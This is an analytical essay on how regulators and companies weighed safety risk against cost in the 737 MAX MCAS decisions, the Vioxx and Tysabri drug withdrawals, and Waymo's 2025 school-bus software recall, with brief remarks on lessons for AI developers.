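The 2018 worksheet used thresholds of 0.02 weighted events and a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight hour to decide whether the fault needed fixing. It used a limit of three deaths for the period while the fix was being made. The FAA did not apply the stricter limit of one death, although Boeing's repair was meant to prevent a second crash.

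The MAX failed one of the two tests of whether a fix was needed and passed the other. Its 2,921 expected deaths were almost a thousand times the draft's guideline of three. But if each aircraft flew nine hours a day for 45 years, the risk to a person on board was only about 1 in 44 million per flight hour, well within the guideline. The results differ because a small risk per flight adds up over 4,800 aircraft and several decades. On these figures, Boeing had to repair the software, but there was no emergency.

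### From the first crash to the second

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS more than 20 times.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable part of the tail that MCAS controlled. The directive listed nine possible signs of trouble but did not mention MCAS, which FAA staff had named in a draft before the agency removed it. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later said the name might have confused pilots in an emergency because it was not in their manuals. Many airlines asked Boeing for information, and three days after the directive it described MCAS to them. At a meeting on 27 November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a software fix would take "maybe six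 weeks-ish".

The FAA finished its risk analysis on 3 December, and a review board considered it on 11 December. At that point, the agency expected the fix by July 2019, about seven months later. The analysis worksheet states that fleet risk was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until then. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM risk analysis was consistent with the FAA's. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the worldwide fleet to 387.

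On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA completed another TARAM analysis on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX in December. He said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a projection, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. Dickson, who joined the FAA after both crashes, answered that the analysis had helped the agency decide how quickly to require a fix. According to Aerospace America, he also defended the decision not to ground the plane, saying the FAA had believed its emergency directive was enough for the time being.

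The 15 crashes that made the headlines were projected to happen only if the FAA left the software unchanged for decades, which it never planned to do. A grounding in December would have prevented only the deaths expected before July.

His account of what the agency knew is weaker. He told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but he later confirmed in writing that it had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The Democratic staff who wrote the committee's report could not establish which senior officials had seen the analysis, because the FAA declined to answer. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told them he was not familiar with the analysis's details. In February 2019, he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

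### Two expected deaths in seven months

As a rough estimate, 2,921 deaths across 4,800 aircraft over 45 years is 0.0135 deaths per aircraft per year. For 400 aircraft over seven months, that gives about 3.2 expected deaths (0.0135 × 400 × 7/12). With a fleet life of 30 years instead of 45, it would be 4.7. This illustration assumes that every aircraft carries the same risk every year and that the fleet stays at 400.

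The FAA's own worksheet gives a lower figure for the fix window, about two expected deaths against the limit of three. A smaller average fleet or fewer flying hours would explain the difference. At 190 deaths per crash, two expected deaths mean the agency accepted roughly a 1% chance of another crash before the repair.

The FAA did not put a dollar value on this risk. At the transport department's 2015 value of $9.6 million per death, preventing two expected deaths was worth about $19 million, or about $225 per aircraft per day across 400 aircraft over seven months. If keeping an airliner on the ground costs, say, $10,000 a day, grounding the fleet for that period would have cost $852 million, or $426 million per death averted. On the FAA's figures, continued flight was consistent even with valuing a life at more than 40 times the official amount.

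The limit of three deaths therefore caps the expected harm the public may bear while a manufacturer works on a repair, but it doesn't set a fixed price per death. The limit is the same whether a grounding would idle ten aircraft or ten thousand, so the amount the FAA is implicitly willing to spend to prevent each death varies from one fault to the next.

### The assumption about pilots

All these results depend on the assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected the other 99 to react successfully within 10 seconds.

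In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS misfire and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of telling the FAA.

The agency also had its own reasons for doubt, because its directive was meant to prepare crews for MCAS but neither named the system nor required training on it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the warning signs of an MCAS misfire differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that this slowed diagnosis.

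Expected deaths rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail. The table starts from the FAA's figure of about two deaths in seven months and varies only that share.

| Crews who fail to respond properly | Expected deaths in seven months | Expected crashes | Time until expected deaths reach three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.01 | 10 months |
| 2% | 4 | 0.02 | 5 months |
| 10% | 20 | 0.1 | 1 month |
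| 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 6 days |

The plan would have exceeded the limit if 1.5% of crews had failed. If 50% had failed, a grounding at $10,000 per aircraft per day would have cost about $8.5 million per death averted, less than the official value of a life. The risk per flight hour would also have passed 1 in 1 million, the level at which the FAA should consider urgent action under the draft handbook.

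The estimate of how often sensors would fail seems to have been about right. If Boeing delivered aircraft at a steady pace, the fleet had flown for roughly 290 aircraft-years by the second crash. At a rate of 1,540 failures over a 45-year fleet life, the FAA should have expected about two sensor failures in that time, or about three if the fleet life was 30 years. Two failures led to crashes. Two events are too few to establish how often crews would fail, but two crashes from about two sensor failures would be very unlikely if crews failed only 1% of the time.

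The time allowed for the repair was also too short. The FAA did not approve the MAX's return to service until 18 November 2020, 23 months after the review board met. At two deaths every seven months, almost seven deaths would have been expected in that time, even if every other input had been correct. The comparison is a little unfair, since the second crash led to a review that went far beyond the software update planned in 2018.

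Outsiders can redo these calculations, as they can with those in Ford's memo, which is one reason to ask AI developers to publish similar limits. But they couldn't do so until the House committee released the worksheet in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

### Reviews and changes since

Congress ordered a review of the FAA's risk assessment method by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The reviewers still made 13 recommendations.

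The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) mainly criticizes how the FAA handled uncertainty. The FAA compared a single best estimate with each guideline. Its engineers sometimes tested a high or low value for one input, but they did not calculate how far the result could move if several inputs were wrong together. The report recommends putting a range around each estimate. If the range crosses the guideline, it recommends that the FAA gather more data or give more weight to other protections, such as safety margins and backup systems. The MAX's range would almost certainly have crossed the guideline, since raising one poorly supported input from 1% to 1.5% was enough to move the estimate past it.

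The reviewers also found no documented process for independent checks of the analyses or the decisions based on them. The FAA had no written guidance on adding up the risks from several faults in the same type of aircraft, so the allowance of three deaths could apply to each fault separately.

In 2023 the transport department's inspector general examined the FAA's response to the crashes. According to HSToday's summary, the agency had followed its process, but it had not updated its guidance in over a decade and lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. The FAA agreed to seven recommendations, including documenting how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet and reviewing whether its numerical guidelines still met its needs.

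In its draft handbook, the FAA partly addresses this by recommending that engineers test high and low values when an input rests on engineering judgment, particularly if the input concerns human reliability or the result is above two-thirds of a guideline. The MAX analysis met both conditions. But the agency advises varying only one or two inputs at a time, and tells engineers not to use deliberately cautious estimates, because these could make a fault look worse than it is and divert limited resources. That advice is sensible for ranking hundreds of faults against each other, but less suitable for deciding whether to keep flying when nobody has measured the most important input.

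The aviation system still relies on pilots to handle a fault while the manufacturer prepares a repair. After smoke from a MAX engine problem endangered two flights in 2023, the inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy but that pilots remained vulnerable without better guidance. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* adds that the number of aircraft needing the permanent fix was growing as Boeing built more.

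The draft's limit of one death for preventing a second catastrophic accident would have ruled out the seven-month plan, which had two expected deaths. But if the FAA had kept its assumption about pilots, the limit would not have grounded the MAX in December 2018. Expected deaths would have reached one after three and a half months, so the aircraft could have flown from the review board's meeting on 11 December until late March, about two weeks after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

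## Two drug withdrawals, Vioxx and Tysabri

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a drug does its patients more good than harm, and usually answers without using money or a fixed number. It has no equivalent of the aviation regulator's limit of three deaths. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other blood clots. Vioxx did not return to the American market. The makers of Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, suspended US sales in February 2005 because of an often fatal brain infection. They resumed sales 17 months later, knowing that the drug would probably cause more of these infections.

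### How the FDA weighs benefit against risk

Every drug can cause harm, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes how reviewers consider the disease, the treatments already available, the drug's benefits, and its risks along with any means of managing them. For each of these, they record the evidence and the uncertainties, then write an overall conclusion in words. A company may submit a calculation that combines benefits and risks, but the agency treats the result as one input to a judgement it calls subjective.

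The FDA will accept a greater risk from a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment than from one that competes with safer alternatives. It is stricter still with preventive medicines, because the people taking them may be healthy. It will also refuse a drug that some patients want if the drug would harm patients overall and doctors cannot tell who would benefit.

This approach avoids putting a price on a life, but it makes the FDA's reasoning harder to check than the reasoning in Ford's memo, because a reader who thinks the agency gave too little weight to strokes has no figure to correct.

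### Recall classes and the options short of withdrawal

When a product already on sale may be dangerous, a committee of FDA scientists carries out a health hazard evaluation. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, lists six factors for the committee to consider: whether anyone has been hurt, which existing conditions could add to the danger, who is most exposed, how serious the harm would be, how likely it is, and its immediate and long-term consequences. The agency then assigns the recall to one of the three classes defined in eCFR's *Title 21*.

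| Class | Hazard from using the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

The rules do not specify how high a "reasonable" probability is, or how low a "remote" one is. The six factors also leave out the product's benefits. That omission makes sense for a contaminated batch of pills, which a pharmacist can replace with a clean one, but the factors are little help with a drug whose danger comes from the same chemistry as its benefit.

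The FDA describes withdrawal as rare, and it has several other options for such drugs. It can lower the recommended dose or limit the drug to the patients who would benefit most. It can require further trials or strengthen the warnings on the label, the strongest being a prominent boxed warning. It can also impose a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may restrict who can prescribe or dispense the drug.

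### The early evidence on Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of rofecoxib, in May 1999. Merck had designed it to avoid the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in late 2004 that the original safety data covered about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

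Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took a high dose of Vioxx, 50 mg a day, and half took naproxen. The Vioxx group had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one person followed for one year), compared with 4.5 in the naproxen group. But over about 2,700 patient-years in each group, 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. For every 1,000 patient-years, Vioxx prevented 24 stomach events and added about six heart attacks. At that dose, Vioxx was a better choice than naproxen only for someone who considered a heart attack less than four times as bad as a stomach event.

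Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx had not harmed it. The trial could not test this claim because it had no placebo group. Kweder explained that patients given a placebo would have been in pain and would have left the study. But for naproxen to account for the whole difference between the two drugs, it would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than low-dose aspirin does.

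The published account of VIGOR also made the danger look smaller. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, reported that the article left out three of the 20 heart attacks. This lowered the relative risk from 5.00 to 4.25. A subpoenaed memo led the editors to conclude that at least two of the article's authors had known about the missing cases more than four months before publication. All three cases were in patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, so leaving them out supported a misleading conclusion that the danger differed for that group.

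The FDA had the full count and published it in 2001. According to LawInfo's *Were there any warning flags that led to Merck's recall of Vioxx?*, the agency wrote to Merck that September, objecting to promotion that played down the heart findings. In April 2002 it approved a new label that described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. The label also cited a trial in Alzheimer's patients that had found no extra risk compared with placebo after 14 months. The FDA told Merck to submit all the cardiovascular data from its continuing trials, and Vioxx stayed on sale for another two and a half years.

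### The trial that ended sales

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps from recurring. Researchers at 108 centres in 29 countries randomly assigned 2,586 people to take 25 mg of Vioxx or an identical placebo every day for three years (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*). Outside experts reviewed each suspected clot without knowing which tablets the patient had taken.

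| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed clot-related event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Heart attacks | 21 | 9 |
| Ischaemic strokes | 11 | 6 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Vioxx caused about seven extra events for every 1,000 people who took it for a year. Bresalier and colleagues reported that the difference appeared only after 18 months, which suggested that short courses were safe. The journal withdrew the 18-month claim in a 2006 correction. VIGOR had found excess heart attacks in patients followed for an average of about seven months.

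Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004 and told it the next day that Vioxx was coming off the market. Kweder credited the agency's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. That gives the agency too much credit, because APPROVe began enrolling patients in February 2000, before VIGOR was published, and Merck had introduced the expert reviews of clots in 1998. The FDA's insistence on seeing the data may still have helped.

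Merck acted within days of learning the placebo result, but more than four years after VIGOR. That delay doesn't establish what price Merck put on a heart attack. If its managers believed that naproxen explained the difference, they expected little or no harm from continued sales. The missing heart attacks are a reason to doubt how carefully Merck tested that belief, but they aren't evidence of how many heart attacks it expected.

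### The disputed toll and the settlement

In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) examined the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan. They compared 8,143 members who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with similar members who had not. After adjusting for other risks, the odds of either event were 59% higher for people taking Vioxx than for people taking its main rival, Celebrex. They found no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

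HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* (2005) reports the resulting upper estimate of 140,000 cases in the United States. It adds that Graham, an FDA scientist, thought up to 40% of the cases might have been fatal, which would mean 56,000 deaths. Only 27% of the cases in the health plan were fatal, and at that rate there would be about 38,000 deaths.

The trials point to fewer deaths than a 27% fatality rate would produce. In APPROVe, the Vioxx group had 14 more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths than the placebo group. At that rate, about four more people would have died in the Vioxx group, but the actual difference was one (five deaths against four). Chance could explain a gap that small. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*, a review of trials and observational studies of this family of painkillers, attributes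 the increase to heart attacks that patients survive.

A worldwide estimate is much less reliable. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* multiplies 80 million users by APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to suggest 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. But the trial's patients took Vioxx daily for an average of 2.4 years, whereas doctors also prescribed it for short-term pain. The estimate therefore applies the same excess risk to someone who took it for a week after a dental operation as to someone who took it for years.

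In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits, which covered about 47,000 groups of plaintiffs. That averages about $103,000 per group, or about 1% of the 2012 value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.1 million. The comparison is unfair to Merck because most claimants were alive. If a heart attack counts as a serious injury on the transport department's scale, it is valued at 0.105 of a VSL, or about $956,000.

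Many claimants would have fallen ill even without Vioxx. At a relative risk of 1.92, the drug accounts for 0.92 ÷ 1.92, or 48%, of the events among people who take it. An average claimant required to prove that Vioxx more likely than not caused their illness would therefore narrowly fail. Multiplying $956,000 by 48% gives $458,000, which is still more than four times the average payment. Many people who were harmed never claimed. If there were 140,000 extra cases, Merck paid an average of about $35,000 per case. The whole fund equals the social cost of about 530 deaths.

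### Why Tysabri came back

Tysabri (natalizumab) keeps inflammatory cells out of the brain. In adults with relapsing multiple sclerosis, it cut the annual rate of relapses by 68%, according to *Paediatric Multiple Sclerosis*. Soon after its launch in November 2004, three patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) describes PML as a viral infection of the cells that insulate nerves in the brain. It can cause weakness, speech problems and confusion. *Biologics in Paediatric Crohn's Disease* puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 and describes the disease as mostly fatal.

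A rate of about 1 per 1,000 implies that the three Tysabri cases came from about 3,000 patients. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Researchers looked for more cases among people who had already taken the drug and found none, which made the high end less likely. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* cites that result as the basis for the drug's return in July 2006.

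Tysabri's return to the market makes sense if patients fear PML less than the relapses the drug prevents. Suppose patients average 0.7 relapses a year without the drug. Over two years, 1,000 of them would have 1,400 relapses. A 68% reduction would prevent about 950 of those, but the drug would also cause one case of PML. A relapse can leave permanent disability, and many of these patients had already tried other treatments. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to take the drug at those odds.

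Sales resumed with conditions. Doctors restricted the drug to people with highly active relapsing disease, and in the United States doctors, infusion centres and patients had to enrol in a programme. Staff checked each patient for new symptoms before every infusion. Patients taking Tysabri for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, had to stop taking other drugs that suppress the immune system. According to *Biologics in Paediatric Crohn's Disease*, this made Tysabri impractical for most of them.

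The conditions did not stop the infections. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 42 cases worldwide by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015. The estimated risk had reached 3.96 per 1,000, four times the original figure, partly because patients were staying on the drug longer. But doctors had identified the main risk factors, which were antibodies to the virus, more than two years of treatment, and earlier use of immunosuppressants.

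The table uses the risks in *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* and assumes 0.7 relapses a year. For patients without antibodies, it counts only two years of benefit.

| Patients | Years of treatment | PML cases per 1,000 | Relapses avoided per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, on the original estimate | 2 | 1 | 950 |
| No antibodies | 2 | 0.07 | 13,600 |
| Antibodies, no earlier immunosuppressants | 6 | 17 | 170 |
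| Antibodies and earlier immunosuppressants | 6 | 27 | 110 |

The average risk therefore applied to hardly anyone. A blood test could show that one patient's risk of PML was about 1 in 14,000 and another's was more than 1 in 60 over six years. Doctors could also watch the second patient more closely. *Presymptomatic Diagnosis with MRI and Adequate Treatment Ameliorate the Outcome* found that patients did better if a brain scan detected PML before they had symptoms.

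Vioxx had no such test. In the APPROVe trial, the relative risk was 9.59 for people with a history of heart or artery disease and 1.58 for everyone else, but there were too few cases to be confident that the relative risks differed between the two groups. Patients could also switch to other painkillers, whereas many people taking Tysabri had run out of good alternatives.

### The risk that patients will accept

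The figure of 950 relapses per infection shows what the trade was, but not whether patients would accept it. Researchers can find out by asking them. In a discrete-choice experiment, patients choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differ in effectiveness, side effects and convenience. A statistical model then estimates how much weight they give to each feature. The maximum acceptable risk is the increase in a side effect that would exactly cancel out a stated benefit:

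Maximum acceptable risk = value of the benefit ÷ value of avoiding one percentage point of risk

In *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, patients with this inflammatory bowel disease would on average accept an added 4.0% risk of serious infection, 2.7% risk of blood clots or 1.5% risk of cancer to raise their chance of remission from 20% to 60%. The cancer figure amounts to one extra cancer for about 27 extra remissions. They would also accept a 0.2% risk of cancer just to take a pill instead of having an infusion.

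The risk patients will accept for a treatment is much closer to the value of a statistical life than a court award is, because patients choose before anyone knows who will be hurt. They trade risk for a health benefit instead of for money. If a patient would pay $20,000 for a benefit and would also accept a 0.2% risk of death to get it, that implies $10 million per expected death. Merck's $103,000 was negotiated after the harm, and depended on how many people had sued and how well they could prove their cases.

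The answers are hypothetical, as in VSL surveys, and averages hide disagreement. *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease* found that most patients wanted the treatment most likely to keep them in remission, but a smaller group would give up some of that chance to avoid infection and cancer. The results also depend on who is surveyed. Tur, Tintoré and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, surveyed 114 people already taking Tysabri, which left out patients who had refused the drug because they found the risk too high. FDA considers such studies most useful when risks are large or patients' views differ widely, but does not accept them as a substitute for proof that a drug works.

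### Where AI differs from medicine

An AI developer could randomly assign far more people to two versions of a model than Merck enrolled in APPROVe, but it would have trouble finding out what happened to them. Merck's researchers examined their patients regularly for three years and collected records of every suspected clot. A developer mostly sees conversations, and an injury that happens after the user closes the app may never appear in one.

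Tysabri patients also have a doctor who can test for antibodies, ask how much risk they will accept and stop the infusions if something looks wrong. Most chatbot users, by contrast, sign up by themselves, and the developer knows little about their health or circumstances. Restricting a model to approved users is the nearest equivalent to Tysabri's programme.

The largest difference between drugs and AI models is who bears the risk. A patient who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of PML also gets the benefit of fewer relapses. A person who loses their savings to a scam written with an AI model may never have used the model, and would accept no risk without a benefit. Opioids are a partial precedent, because FDA counts misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed the drug. But its guidance sets no exchange rate between one person's pain relief and another's overdose, so it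 doesn't give AI developers a way to weigh their users' benefits against harm to strangers.

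## Waymo's school bus recall

Driverless taxis also endanger people who aren't using them, but unlike chatbots they fall under a long-established product safety law. In 2025, taxis operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo kept its cars on the road while it changed their software. Because US recall law covers that software, the company had to file a dated account of the fault and how it responded.

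### What the law counts as a defect

A manufacturer must recall vehicles if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The statute gives no number for "unreasonable". In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court looked for a significant number of failures, and held that what is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how much the part matters to safe driving. Car law therefore has no numerical limit like the aviation regulator's three expected deaths.

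The manufacturer first decides whether its vehicles have a safety defect. If it concludes that they do, it must tell NHTSA and fix them free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall, which the company can contest in court.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that a manufacturer has to disclose the number of vehicles involved, the fault, why it is dangerous, the events that led to the recall and the planned fix. The form doesn't require a probability of injury or an expected number of deaths. Under safety risk, Waymo wrote that passing a stopped bus "may result in an increased risk of collision" and that no collisions had occurred.

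A recall is a legal process that requires a remedy, which can be a software download, so the vehicles don't have to be brought in. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars more than three weeks before it filed the report, and since it owned them all, it had no customers to notify. The filing still mattered because NHTSA can reopen a recall if the remedy turns out to be inadequate.

### The first fix

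Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it forward while the bus's lights were still flashing.

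Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

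By late October, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded 12 illegal passes by Waymo cars, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. On 29 October the school district wrote to Waymo, asking for $2,100 in unpaid fines and immediate action. The next day, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

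The district's lawyers wrote again on 20 November. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 passes since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that at a meeting that month, Waymo's representatives rejected the district's view that the cars threatened students and refused to pause.

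Those five passes don't prove that the fix had failed, because some cars didn't receive the update until 17 November. All 19 passes happened by the 14th, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district's police chief cited stronger evidence, a pass on 1 December, in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

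NHTSA was also pressing Waymo. On 24 November the head of its defects office, Tanya Topka (2025), asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had paused or planned to pause, and whether it would file a recall for the fix. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to issue a recall. Waymo filed the recall report on 10 December, naming the November update as the remedy.

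### More passes after the recall

The recall report links 12 citations to the fault, seven fewer than the number of passes the district counted, so some of the other passes may have had another cause. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't fit the videos, many of which show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. Koopman has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years and is a severe critic of Waymo.

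An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, and outsiders can't tell how often such mistakes happen. Senator Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, how often remote staff intervene, and all refused to say.

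By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets. That is six more in about 16 weeks, including the winter holidays, after 19 passes in roughly the first 12 weeks of the school year. The update therefore seems to have reduced the problem in Austin without ending it. The NTSB began examining another incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

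In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The remedy was therefore incomplete, but incidents didn't necessarily become more frequent, because the agency's investigation ran for almost a year after the fix and the fault had been widespread for only two months before it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not made a finding.

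### What a pause would have cost

In November 2025, Waymo chose between losing some service on school days and accepting a small chance of killing a child. Calculating an implied price requires the numbers below.

| Number needed | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Encounters with stopped school buses | No exact count published |
| Illegal passes | 1.5 a week recorded in Austin before the fix; NHTSA treats its total as confidential |
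| Chance that a pass kills or injures a child | Unknown; no reported injuries in these incidents |
| Share of passes a pause would prevent | Depends on how well the fix worked |
| Cars and hours affected | About 200 cars in Austin, for 8 hours 10 minutes per school day |
| Cost of an idle hour | Unknown outside Waymo |
| Extra crashes if riders switched to human drivers | Only rough estimates from average crash rates |

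The Austin fleet size comes from Koopman. NHTSA may have better data, since it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked what could lead the company to ground its fleet.

The cost of preventing each pass depends heavily on the missing numbers. The district's pause would have idled 200 cars for a total of about 8,170 car-hours a week. If each hour cost Waymo and its riders $20 in total, for example, the pause would have cost about $163,000 a week. If it prevented 1.5 passes a week, that would have been about $109,000 per pass.

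At the federal value of $14.2 million per death, the pause would have been worth its cost only if at least 1 in 130 of the passes it prevented would have killed a child. The real chance must be far lower. Austin issued more than 7,000 tickets to drivers of all kinds for passing school buses in the autumn term, and at that rate those passes would have killed more than 50 children. If 1 pass in 7,000 were fatal, the pause would have cost about $760 million per death averted.

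Waymo's refusal to pause therefore puts almost no useful limit on the price it set on a child's life. The cameras missed some passes, and counting injuries would strengthen the case for a pause, but even if the harm were ten times as great, a pause would still cost $76 million per death prevented. Waymo's managers may also have thought on 20 November that the update had fixed the fault, in which case they would have expected a pause to prevent almost no harm. That belief was much harder to defend after 1 December.

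The calculation changes if Waymo had a cheaper option than the full pause the district demanded. Koopman suggests several, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the times children use them, tracking the buses, or putting safety drivers in the cars. He notes that the district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. If a narrower restriction had cost 1% as much as the full pause and prevented the same passes, it would have been worthwhile if 1 pass in 13,000 killed a child. One term of tickets in one city is too little evidence to rule out that rate.

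Fines gave Waymo little reason to look for such an option. Bot Mutiny reports a fine of $300 per ticket, so 25 tickets cost $7,500. If one of its cars had hit a child, the company would have lost trust and paid far more in damages, but its managers evidently thought that was unlikely.

### The argument from a better average

Waymo defended its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That is a reduction of about 92%. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

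Peer-reviewed research supports the pedestrian figure. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and also found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. There is much less evidence on deaths. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so even the 100 million miles Waymo's system had completed by July 2025 were too few for a reliable comparison.

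The decision whether to fix the fault depends on comparing Waymo's service with the fault to the same service with the fault fixed or the cars kept away from school buses. Waymo's average safety advantage over human drivers doesn't settle that decision, even if it is as large as the company claims. If human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars would cause 20, a fault that adds one crash still leaves Waymo with 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but fixing the fault would prevent the added crash.

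The average does matter if a restriction sends riders back to human drivers. NHTSA's estimates of two million miles a week and 2,000 cars imply about 1,000 miles per car each week. If driving is spread evenly over the week, the Austin pause would have removed about 49,000 miles a week. If human drivers had driven all those miles instead, and Waymo's cars would have avoided 80% of the resulting deaths, the pause would have caused about 0.0005 extra deaths a week. The pause would have saved lives overall only if more than about 1 pass in 3,200 killed a child.

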